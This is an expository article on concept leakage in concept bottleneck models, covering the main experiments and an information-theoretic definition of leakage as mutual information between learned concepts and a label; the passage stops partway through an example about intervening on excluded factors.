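# Concept leakage: measuring what learned concepts reveal about a label beyond their intended meaning

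## Concept-based models and the measurement of information

Concept leakage affects concept-based models, which are neural networks that first compute named properties of an input, such as "has fur" or "has a tail", and then predict a label, such as "cat", from those properties. The properties are called concepts, and they are meant to let a person see why the model chose the label.

Leakage occurs when the learned version of a concept carries information beyond the concept's intended meaning. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez give an example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A model with only the concepts "fur" and "tail" should be unable to tell cats from dogs, but it can if it gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for every cat and a slightly lower one for every dog.

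Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in an early experiment on handwritten digits, and most later work treats it as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disagrees, arguing that a model with an incomplete list of concepts often needs some of the extra information to be accurate. The dispute is about how much information a concept carries and what that information is about. Following it requires some knowledge of how these models work and a few quantities from information theory.

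### One prediction, step by step

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. The idea predates *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), but that paper showed how to build one from any ordinary neural network. A concept encoder, g, turns an input x into a short list of numbers, one for each concept. A label head, f, then turns those numbers into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The list is called the bottleneck because the head has no other access to the input.

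Suppose the input is a picture of a cat. In an illustration by Havasi and colleagues, the encoder's output includes 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" (a mistake) and 0.8 for "claws", and the head gives a probability of 0.9 to "T. rex" and 0.1 to "cat". How does the head get there? Usually it is linear. In the form that Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *GlanceNets*, give, it computes a score for each label y,

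score(y) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

where the m's are the learned concept values and the w's are weights that belong to that label. A function called the softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. The weights in this table are invented, but they reproduce the probabilities above.

| Concept | Learned value | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "T. rex" |
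|---|---|---|---|
| carnivore | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| two-legged | 0.9 | −3 | 3 |
| claws | 0.8 | 4 | 0 |

"Cat" scores 0.9 − 2.7 + 3.2 = 1.4 and "T. rex" scores 0.9 + 2.7 + 0 = 3.6. The softmax turns that difference of 2.2 into odds of about nine to one in favor of "T. rex".

The explanation of the prediction is the list of weights and concept values for the winning label: (1, 0.9), (3, 0.9), (0, 0.8). A reader can see that "two-legged" contributed 2.7 of the 3.6 points, look at the picture, and notice that the animal has four legs. A more complicated head doesn't provide such a list. Koh and colleagues used a linear head for birds but a small three-layer network for x-rays.

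### Soft concepts, hard concepts and three ways of training

The values in the table are soft concepts, meaning that the head receives real numbers, in this case probabilities. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded score from which the encoder computes the probability. With hard concepts, the head receives only a 1 or a 0. In the hard models of Havasi and colleagues, a value of 0.9 for "two-legged" means that the model averages the head's predictions for a 1 and a 0, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

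Training requires examples that people have annotated with both the concepts and the label. Koh and colleagues used two such datasets. The first has 36,369 knee x-rays annotated with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the label is a grade for the severity of arthritis. The second has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, annotated with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They took an existing image network, resized one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and added a loss that penalises differences between each neuron's output and its annotation. They then compared three training regimes.

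- In independent training, the encoder learns to reproduce the annotated concepts and the head learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts. The head first meets the encoder's output at test time.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, in the same way, and the head then learns from the encoder's output, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ means weak supervision of the concepts. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network, and as it grows without limit the regime approaches sequential training.

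The regimes differ in how far the encoder and the head can adapt to each other. An independently trained head cannot learn to exploit quirks in the encoder's outputs, because it is not trained on them. A sequentially trained head can, and in joint training the encoder can also change its outputs to suit the head. On the bird photographs, the independent and sequential models misclassified 24.0% and 24.3% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. On the x-rays, all three concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network.

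### Concept accuracy and its blind spot

The usual check on the concepts is concept accuracy, the share of concept values that the encoder gets right. For yes-or-no concepts, this means converting each probability to a yes or no, normally with a threshold of 0.5, and comparing it with the annotation. The bird models did very well by this measure, with concept errors between 3.1% and 3.4%. The joint model, which had the most freedom to put other information into its concepts, had the lowest error.

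A model can have high concept accuracy and still leak. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 both count as "fur present", so both are correct for a furry animal. If the encoder produces 0.97 for cats and 0.91 for dogs, the head can use the difference to tell the species apart while concept accuracy stays at 100%. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a small artificial task with two concepts. A hard model and a jointly trained soft model had nearly the same concept accuracy, but in the soft model the values of the first concept also varied with the label and with the other concept.

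### Correcting a concept by hand

A concept intervention replaces a learned concept value with the correct one at test time, and the head then predicts again. In the cat example, setting "two-legged" to 0 raises the score for "cat" to 4.1 and lowers the score for "T. rex" to 0.9, so the probability of "cat" goes from 0.1 to 0.96.

Correcting a concept is less direct with logits, because a logit has no natural value for "certainly present". Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of each concept's logit over the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". For birds, they also corrected related attributes together, because a person who can see the wing knows its colour and need not answer a separate question about each colour. They left alone any bird concept that was not visible in the photograph. With a simulated expert who was never wrong, correcting two of the ten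 x-ray concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

However, the error of one of their models, a joint model with a λ of 0.01, rose slightly when they gave it the true concepts. Its head had learned to use values that no longer matched the annotated concepts well, so it was not suited to the correct ones. Leakage can have the same effect, because setting "fur" to exactly 1 removes any other information the old value carried.

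### Explaining a finished network instead

Post-hoc explainers take a network that was not trained on concepts and try to find concepts in its internal activity, for instance by fitting a simple classifier (a probe) that predicts "has black wings" from the activity of one layer. When Koh and colleagues tried this on their ordinary networks, the probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, it is unclear how to change the network's activity to alter one concept and nothing else, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction at all. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add that the extracted concepts and the network's own activity may not contain the same information, so the explanation may not report what the prediction depends on (a lack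 of faithfulness). In a bottleneck model, the label does depend on the listed values by construction, but this does not determine what the values mean.

### Information, in coins

Some measures of leakage only track accuracy, such as how it changes when someone corrects the concepts. Several others are built from a few quantities in information theory, which can be explained using just a coin.

**Log-likelihood** scores probabilistic predictions. It is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, averaged over many cases. The unit is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average log-likelihood of −1 bit. One that gives heads 0.9 gets −0.47 bits. One that gives heads 0.99 gets −0.68 bits,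 which is worse than −0.47 because it gave tails a probability of only 0.01. The average is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

**Entropy**, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes it as the average surprise of an event, where an outcome with probability p has surprise log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the bent coin 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides 0 bits. Entropy is the negative of the best average log-likelihood that a predictor can reach without seeing any input.

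**Mutual information**, I(A;B), is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from knowing B:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

where H(A|B) is the entropy of A that remains once B is known. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result, but the friend gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is that of the bent coin, 0.47, so the report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. The quantity is symmetric, it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two things are independent. It also picks up any kind of statistical dependence, whereas correlation picks up only the linear kind.

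**Conditional mutual information**, I(X;Y|Z), is what *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) calls "the value of knowing Y for the prediction of X" when one already knows Z. If a friend sends the same report twice, the second copy adds no information given the first. Conditioning can also increase the information. Suppose we toss two fair coins and ask whether they match. The second coin alone provides 0 bits about the answer, but it provides 1 bit to someone who has already seen the first. Havasi and colleagues use this quantity to define when a list of concepts is complete: I(label; image | annotated concepts) is zero, so the image adds no information about the label once the true concepts are known.

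**The data-processing inequality** states that information can only shrink or stay the same as it passes along a chain. If C depends on A only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). Suppose the friend's report goes through a second friend, who also garbles one message in ten. The final message is now wrong 18% of the time, and the information it carries about the toss falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Similarly, an encoder can only make information easier to use, so its concepts cannot carry more information about the label than the image does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists the inequality among the results that conflict with intuitions from machine learning. The conflict is understandable, since training an encoder feels like creating information.

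In the example of the furry animals, suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit, and that the encoder gives "fur" 0.97 on every cat and 0.91 on every dog. The soft concept then carries the whole bit about the label. Rounding is a processing step that gives every animal a 1 for "fur", so the rounded concept carries 0 bits. Concept accuracy depends only on the rounded value. Giving a dog 0.91 instead of 0.97 also lowers the log-likelihood of the correct concept by only about 0.09 bits.

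### Generative factors

Mutual information measures how much information a concept carries about another variable. Judging whether the concept should carry that information also requires an account of what produces the images. Marconato and colleagues start from generative factors, G, the properties of the world that produce an input. One of their examples is dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn images of a white shape on a black background. Its factors include the shape, its size and its position. If a model is meant to have concepts only for shape and size, those are the intended factors and position is an excluded one.

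Two factors can be correlated in a data set although neither causes the other. If most of the large shapes in a set of drawn images were near the top, size would predict position, and even a perfectly clean concept of size would carry some information about position. Observing the data cannot distinguish this from leakage, but intervening on a factor can. An intervention, written do(G ← g) in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, forces a factor to a chosen value regardless of what would normally have determined it. Marconato and colleagues compare it to turning a knob. With drawn images, one can intervene directly by drawing the same shape at the same size in a different position, running the encoder again, and checking whether the concepts for shape and size have changed. Photographs rarely allow this. Some factors are also causally linked, so intervening on one changes another,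 as when heating a piece of metal changes its colour.

Intervening on a factor changes the world, or at least the image, and the encoder then recomputes its values, whereas the concept intervention described earlier leaves the image alone and overwrites a value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give a medical example in which the two have different effects. Swelling of the knee may accompany arthritis without causing it, so correcting a model's value for "swelling" can make its arthritis grade more accurate, while making a patient's knee swell would not affect the arthritis.

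## Labels predicted from concepts that should not predict them

The earliest evidence of leakage comes from experiments with concepts that carry little or no information about a label. If a model's learned versions of those concepts predict the label anyway, the encoder must have put other information from the image into them.

### X-ray grades from a single concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reused the knee x-rays of Koh and colleagues but gave each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. A single concept predicts the arthritis grade poorly. To measure how poorly, they also predicted the grade from that concept's annotated value, a baseline they call the concept oracle. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the grade.

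| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept (best to worst of the ten) | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations (the oracle) | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint models predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with all ten. Their single predicted concept always gave better results than the annotated one, so it carried much more information about the grade than the concept it was named after. Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training, which encourages the encoder to pass on anything that helps predict the label. They judged the sequential and independent models to be about as accurate as the oracle, but the sequential models had slightly lower errors than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and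 the same error for the tenth. This suggests that some extra information reaches the predicted concepts even when the encoder is trained without the label.

### Odd and even digits

A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed this much more clearly. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a model with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The label was whether the digit is odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so the true concepts cannot predict the label with better than 50% accuracy. With sequential training and soft concepts, the head still classified 69% of the test images correctly.

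Their description doesn't make clear whether the encoder was trained on any 4s and 5s. Two later groups repeated the test and made opposite choices. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), who give the digits as 3 and 4 in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, removed them from the encoder's training data as well, leaving only negative examples. Marconato and colleagues, for *GlanceNets*, trained the encoder only on 4s and 5s. The first group got an accuracy of 67.3% and the second about 64%.

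Lockhart and colleagues also ran a version with all ten digits present. The true concepts then determine the label only for the 3s and 4s, about a fifth of the images, so they should allow an accuracy of about 60%. Hard concepts gave 59.6% and soft concepts 64.2%. Leakage was smaller than in the version without 3s and 4s, but it still occurred, so it did not depend on hiding digits from the encoder. In the version without those digits, hard concepts reduced the accuracy to 50.5%.

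### Distance from the boundary

A classifier for "is a 4" can help to classify a 7. It draws a boundary through the space of possible images, with the 4s on one side. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that the probability it outputs depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Images on the "no" side lie at different distances, so they get different probabilities. If even digits tend to lie farther from the boundary than odd ones, the probability helps to distinguish even digits from odd ones.

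Lockhart and colleagues reproduce the effect with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is true for the upper two clusters and false for the lower two. The soft values in this table are illustrative, taking the encoder's score to be a point's height.

| Center of cluster | True concept | Label | Soft value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | yes | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
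| (1, −1) | no | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | no | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Each value of the concept covers one cluster of each label, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. But the four soft values are all different, so a predictor can learn from a few examples which value goes with which label. Lockhart and colleagues used a very simple predictor that gives each new point the majority label of its three nearest neighbors. It was right 85.6% of the time with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard ones.

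For the digits, Mahinpei and colleagues looked at the first principal component, the direction along which the images differ most. An image's position along this direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the output for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the output for "is a 5". So both outputs partly recorded a general feature of the images that helps predict the label.

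Even meaningless concepts can predict a label. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues kept only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random flat cut through the space of images, counting every image on one side as a "yes". They again used the concepts to predict whether the digit was even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
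|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The advantage of soft concepts grew from 3.4 to 14.1 percentage points. Hard concepts also did far better than chance, because many random cuts together locate an image fairly well. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that hard concepts can carry unintended information too.

The size of the effect also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In a synthetic data set where the true concepts gave an accuracy of 74.5%, the learned ones gave 95.9% when the encoder passed on unbounded scores and 89.5% when it limited them to between 0 and 1. Such effects can mislead anyone who reads a model's accuracy as a finding about the world. In an example by Mahinpei and colleagues, a learned value for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease very well even in data where actual tremors and the disease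 are not strongly correlated.

### Three remedies

Training the encoder without the label, the remedy the x-ray results suggested, did not stop the concepts from leaking in the digit test. Mahinpei and colleagues tried two other remedies.

One was to give the model somewhere else to put the information. A jointly trained encoder may overload its named concepts because the bottleneck has no room for anything else, so an extra dimension without a name might relieve them. The test data came from three independent random numbers, x, y and z. The concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two of them are. A first model had concepts for x and y only. When x and y have the same sign they settle the label, and otherwise it depends on z, so the two true concepts allow an accuracy of 75% at most. The model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concepts also predicted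 the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. (The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

Adding the unnamed dimension lowered those two figures only to 0.68 and 0.69. The new dimension also did not reliably represent the missing concept, since its AUC for the sign of z was 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 over repeated runs. Even a model with all three concepts named had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 between each concept and the other two, although each concept is independent of the other two in the data. Espinosa Zarlenga's defense of leakage is about cases like the two-concept model.

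The other remedy was concept whitening (Chen et al., 2020), which removes the correlations between a layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that each named concept lines up with one dimension. Mahinpei and colleagues used it to train a model to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4, with one dimension for "is a 1" and one for "is a 2". Although they picked a run that passed the method's own purity checks, a separate small network could recover "is a 1", "is a 2" or "is a 3" from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

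The paper gives two reasons. Each dimension in this kind of network is a grid of values, which the purity checks reduce to one number. Whitening also removes only correlation, so nonlinear dependence between dimensions can remain. The test was somewhat unfair to the method, because the model's final layer received only the average of each grid and could not have used everything that the separate network found. But the model's explanation was still misleading, because the final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the label.

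### Where in the image a concept comes from

Margeloiu and colleagues also examined which parts of a photograph a concept prediction depends on, using saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects an output. In the bird models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg with every mapping method they tried. This happened with both joint and independent training, and on images where the models predicted the concept correctly.

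A likely explanation is that every bird of a species has the same concept values in the training data, so an encoder can get "leg color" right by recognizing the species from any part of the body. Later results fit this explanation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was often important for unrelated concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that models for chest x-rays used nearly the same pixels for every concept, while models for playing cards used clearly different pixels for each. The x-ray annotations, like the bird annotations, were the same for a whole class.

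Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to these models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) altered the image instead. In one test, they masked one concept's region and checked whether the value of an unrelated concept changed. Many models failed such tests, even on data with no misleading correlation to learn.

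Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage, and either can occur without the other. An encoder could infer "leg color" from the bird's wings and pass on only a yes or no that matches the annotation exactly, which would give the head no extra information. It could also compute "fur" from the fur alone and still leak, because cat fur and dog fur look different. A saliency map that covers the wrong part of the bird is therefore a reason to suspect a concept, but it does not measure leakage.

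### Position from shape and size

The dSprites images allow a cleaner test than digits because position is a separate factor from shape and size. Marconato and colleagues trained an encoder on images annotated for shape, size and rotation, which varied freely while the object stayed near the center. They then froze the encoder, moved the objects toward opposite corners, and fitted a linear classifier to predict a label that depended only on position.

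The leakage score is 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 80%, equivalent to an accuracy of 90%, so a classifier could predict quite reliably where the shape was from concepts for shape, size and rotation. On the digits, the same kind of model scored about 28%.

GlanceNets, which Marconato and colleagues proposed as a solution, add a decoder that redraws the image from the encoder's output and a step that rejects unfamiliar images. Without the rejection step, a GlanceNet leaked more than the ordinary model, with 98% on dSprites and about 30% on the digits. Alignment means that each learned concept tracks a single human concept in a simple way. GlanceNets had done better in 13 of 15 comparisons of alignment on test images similar to the training images, but this did not prevent leakage on images of a new kind.

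Marconato and colleagues explain leakage as a form of domain shift, where test data come from a different distribution than training data. In their account, leakage occurs when some factors vary in training while others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically dependent. A concept that tracks the first group then also carries information about the second, which varies only at test time. More annotations of the first group would make leakage worse, because a concept that tracks its own factor more closely also carries more information about anything correlated with it.

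The experiments support only part of this account. Shape, size and position are independent in dSprites, yet leakage was larger there than on the digits, so statistical dependence doesn't seem necessary for leakage. A simpler explanation is that the encoder didn't learn to ignore position because position never changed in training. The account also leaves out leakage that occurs without any shift in the data. The joint x-ray models and the models with x, y and z both leaked on the same kind of data they had trained on. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues later extended the account to cover such data.

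### Rejecting unfamiliar images

If leakage comes from unfamiliar images, a model can avoid it by detecting them. Marconato and colleagues gave GlanceNets two checks adapted from work on open-set recognition, which is classification where some inputs belong to none of the known classes. A GlanceNet rejects an image if the decoder redraws it badly or if the encoder's output is too far from the typical output for every known class. Each threshold lets 95% of the training images pass. In a model trained only on 4s and 5s, a 3 may fail because its output is far from both classes, and an 8 because the decoder redraws it badly.

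With this step, leakage fell to about 2% on the digits and to almost nothing on dSprites. Marconato and colleagues describe GlanceNets as leak-proof on this basis. But the scores are low largely because they gave each rejected image a random label. The model rejected about 85% of the digits. Random labels are right half the time, so the rejected images add nothing to the score, and it could reach only about 15% even if the concepts revealed the label perfectly for every accepted image. An overall score of 2% corresponds to roughly 13% on the accepted images. A bottleneck model with very leaky concepts would also score close to zero if it rejected nearly all the test images.

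Rejection therefore doesn't show that the concepts are free of leakage, and the scores without it indicate that they were not. Rejection is still useful in practice, because a model that gives no answer can't base one on leaked information. The drawbacks are that the rejected images get no useful answer and that the two thresholds together may also reject up to 10% of familiar images. Rejection also doesn't help when the leaky images are familiar ones, such as ordinary photographs of cats and dogs.

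### What the tests have in common

The digit and dSprites tests use the same procedure. The experimenter chooses a label that the concepts should not determine, freezes the encoder so that the new label cannot influence it, fits a new predictor to the learned concepts, and compares its accuracy with chance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) similarly describes earlier measurements of leakage as the label accuracy that remains when the bottleneck contains only irrelevant concepts. High accuracy is convincing evidence of leakage, because the information must have come through the concepts, but it is much less clear how to interpret a particular accuracy value.

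The result can depend on the choice of predictor, because a weak predictor can miss information that a stronger one would find. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the concepts are clean or that the predictor was too simple. Accuracy in the digit tests was 69% with a neural network, 67.3% with nearest neighbors and about 64% with a linear classifier, but the encoders differed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the predictor.

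The result also depends on the test images. The dSprites encoder scored 80% when the shapes' positions varied, but a test using only centered shapes would find no leakage of position, because there would be no differences in position to predict.

Chance is a suitable baseline only if the true concepts carry no information about the label. This is true of the digits without 4s and 5s, but not of the random cuts, where hard concepts alone reached 78%, or of the x-rays, where Margeloiu and colleagues had to use the annotated concept as the baseline instead. Chance accuracy is 50% only when both labels are equally common.

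The recipe also takes the intended meaning of a soft concept for granted, although it is not obvious what such a concept should contain. A badly written 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. If the value for "is a 4" is the probability that the image shows a 4, it should arguably be higher for the 9, but the test counts any useful difference between the 9 and the 0 as leakage because neither digit is a 4.

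Marconato and colleagues (2023) compare the best possible label predictor with the best one that sees no input, rather than comparing a particular predictor with chance.

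## Leakage as the gap between two best predictors

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues define leakage as the score of the best label predictor that uses the learned concepts minus the score of the best one that has no input. The concepts should carry no information about this label, so if the first predictor scores higher, the concepts must contain something extra. Under this definition, the amount of leakage in the digit and dSprites tests doesn't depend on which classifier an experimenter tries.

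### The definition, symbol by symbol

The paper's Definition 7 divides the generative factors into intended factors, Gᵢₙ, and excluded factors, Gₑₓ. The label Y must depend only on the excluded factors.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example with drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Gᵢₙ | intended factors | shape and size |
| Gₑₓ | excluded factors | position |
| Y | a label that depends only on Gₑₓ | 1 if the shape is nearer the top-right corner, 0 if it is nearer the bottom-left |
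| M | learned concepts | the encoder's values for shape and size |
| q(y∣m) | a predictor that sees the concepts | a classifier that guesses the corner from M |
| r(y) | a predictor that sees no input | one fixed probability for each corner |

An excluded factor can have a name. Suppose a model has concepts for fur, tail and claws, and only the claws distinguish cats from dogs. To check whether "fur" and "tail" leak, the experimenter treats the claws as an excluded factor and leaves the model's value for "claws" out of M. M also leaves out any unnamed dimensions the model uses for other purposes, such as reconstructing the image.

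As in the earlier tests, the experimenter freezes the encoder before fitting any predictor of Y.

Some encoders are random and can produce different concept values for the same image. The definition therefore averages the predictions over the values m that the encoder may produce for an image x:

q(y∣x) = average of q(y∣m) over m drawn from the encoder's distribution for x

An ordinary encoder gives the same values every time, so the average has a single term and q(y∣x) is just q(y∣m). (The printed definition has p(y∣m) inside this average, but the proofs make clear that it means the predictor q.) The leakage gap is then

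Λ = max over q of E[log q(y∣x)] − max over r of E[log r(y)]

where E is the average over all images and labels. Each term is an average log-likelihood, here in nats. The averages are over the true distribution of images and labels, not over a particular test set.

### Why both predictors are the best possible

Taking the maximum over q removes the risk that a weak classifier misses information in the concepts. Marconato and colleagues assume q and r are flexible enough to represent any reasonably well-behaved function, and give deep neural networks as an example.

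However, Λ also counts information that no practical label head could use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code. Similarly, a learned concept could encode a shape's position in a form too complex for any linear head to use, and Λ would still count it in full. Xu and colleagues define the same difference for a restricted set of predictors, which is closer to what an experimenter can estimate.

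The uninformed predictor must also be the best of its kind, so its probabilities must match how often each label occurs. Suppose the label is positive for 90% of images. A predictor that always gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 scores −0.693 nats, and one that always gives it 0.9 scores −0.325. If the first were the baseline, a concept with the same value for every image would appear to leak 0.368 nats, because a predictor given the concept could assign 0.9 every time without using it.

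For any uninformed predictor r, the average log-likelihood can be split into two parts:

E[log r(y)] = Σ p(y) log r(y) = −H(Y) − KL(p‖r)

Here p(y) is the true frequency of each label, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the log-likelihood a predictor loses by using r instead of the true frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals p. The best uninformed predictor therefore gives each label a probability equal to its true frequency, and its score is −H(Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the label. In the example, H(Y) is 0.325 nats, and answering 0.5 loses another 0.368 nats, which is the amount the constant concept seemed to leak.

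When both predictors are optimal, Λ can't be negative, because the informed predictor can always ignore the concepts and predict the label frequencies. Xu and colleagues call this property optional ignorance and require it of any set of predictors, since without it extra information could make the best prediction worse.

### The gap as mutual information

For an encoder without randomness, the same argument gives the score of the informed predictor. Take all the images with a particular concept value m. The best forecast for them is the true frequency of each label among them, p(y∣m), and its score is minus the entropy of the label within that group. Averaging over the groups gives −H(Y∣M). The gap is therefore

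Λ = −H(Y∣M) − (−H(Y)) = H(Y) − H(Y∣M) = I(M;Y)

which is the mutual information between the learned concepts and the label. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the same identity for any observation and any quantity with finitely many values.

Suppose, for example, that the two labels, 0 and 1, are equally common and that M is a single yes-or-no concept. The label matches the concept in 70% of cases, whether the concept is 0 or 1, so the best predictor is right 70% of the time.

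- H(Y) = ln 2 = 0.693
- H(Y∣M) = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611
- Λ = 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats

This is only 12% of the 0.693 nats that a perfect concept would provide, although an accuracy of 70% is 40% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label rises from 0.50 without the concept to 0.54 with it.

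Accuracy alone doesn't determine the gap. Suppose instead that a concept determines the label for 40% of images and has the same uninformative value for all the others, with the two labels equally common in both groups. The best predictor is right on all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is again 70%, but Λ is 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277 nats. When two labels are equally common and the best possible accuracy is 70%, the gap always lies between the values in these two cases, 0.082 and 0.277 nats.

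The lower limit can be used to translate some older results into bounds on the gap. The 90% accuracy in the dSprites test implies a gap of at least 0.368 nats if both corners were equally common. The gap could be larger, because the test used a linear classifier and a better one might have been more accurate.

### Why log-likelihood and not accuracy

A concept can be informative about a label without changing the best guess. Suppose the label is positive for 90% of images, and a yes-or-no concept divides the images into two equal groups. The label is positive for 98% of images in one group and 82% in the other. The best guess is "positive" in both groups, so accuracy is 90% with or without the concept, and a test based on accuracy doesn't detect the information the concept carries about the label.

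The log-likelihoods do differ:

| | Share of positive labels | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 90% | 0.325 |
| First group | 98% | 0.098 |
| Second group | 82% | 0.471 |

The average entropy of the two groups is 0.285, so Λ = 0.325 − 0.285 = 0.040 nats. This is about 12% of the label's entropy, the same share as in the 70% example, where the concept raised accuracy by 20 points. A negative label is nine times as common in the second group as in the first (18% against 2%), which would be very useful to someone deciding which cases to check by hand.

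Log-likelihood depends on the whole forecast, so it changes when the predicted probability of a label moves from 0.82 to 0.98. Accuracy stays the same because it depends only on which label is predicted to be more likely. Log-likelihood is also a proper score, which means that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

However, other scores are proper too, including one based on squared error, which would also detect the difference between the groups. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a stronger reason to prefer the logarithm. For any loss function, it defines the benefit of an observation as how much the observation reduces the lowest achievable average loss. Its single requirement, the data processing axiom, is that recoding the label must not increase this benefit if the new label preserves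 all the information the old one carried about the observation.

Accuracy violates this requirement. Suppose a collection of photographs is 40% birds, 30% cats and 30% dogs, and the observation is whether the animal has feathers. If cats and dogs are merged into one label, the new label is just as closely related to feathers as the original, because feathers don't help to tell cats from dogs.

| | Three labels | Cats and dogs merged |
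|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without the observation | 40% | 60% |
| Best accuracy with the observation | 70% | 100% |
| Benefit in accuracy | 30 points | 40 points |
| Benefit in log-likelihood | 0.673 nats | 0.673 nats |

If usefulness is measured by accuracy, merging the labels makes the observation seem more useful, even though the animals and their feathers haven't changed. Jiao and colleagues prove that for labels with three or more values, mutual information is the only measure of this kind that satisfies the requirement, up to a constant factor that sets the unit, such as bits or nats.

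The theorem doesn't cover two-valued labels, which the digit and dSprites tests both use. Jiao and colleagues show that for such labels the requirement allows a family of measures, one for every symmetric convex function of the two probabilities. This family includes the gain in accuracy and the gain in squared error. The 98% and 82% groups are a good reason to reject accuracy, but squared error remains a legitimate alternative for a two-valued label.

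The logarithm is then partly a convenience. It works the same way for any number of labels, and it connects the gap to entropy and mutual information. It also fits how people already train classifiers. As *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out, the usual cross-entropy loss pushes training toward the predictor with the highest log-likelihood, so training an ordinary classifier on the concepts is already a search for the first term of Λ.

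### Setting the excluded factors by intervention

A positive I(M;Y) does not always indicate leakage. For example, a collection of drawn sprites might have half near the top-right corner and half near the bottom-left. Because of how someone assembled the collection, 80% of the top-right sprites are squares and 80% of the bottom-left sprites are not. An encoder has one concept, "is a square", which is 1 for every square and 0 for every other shape, wherever the sprite is.

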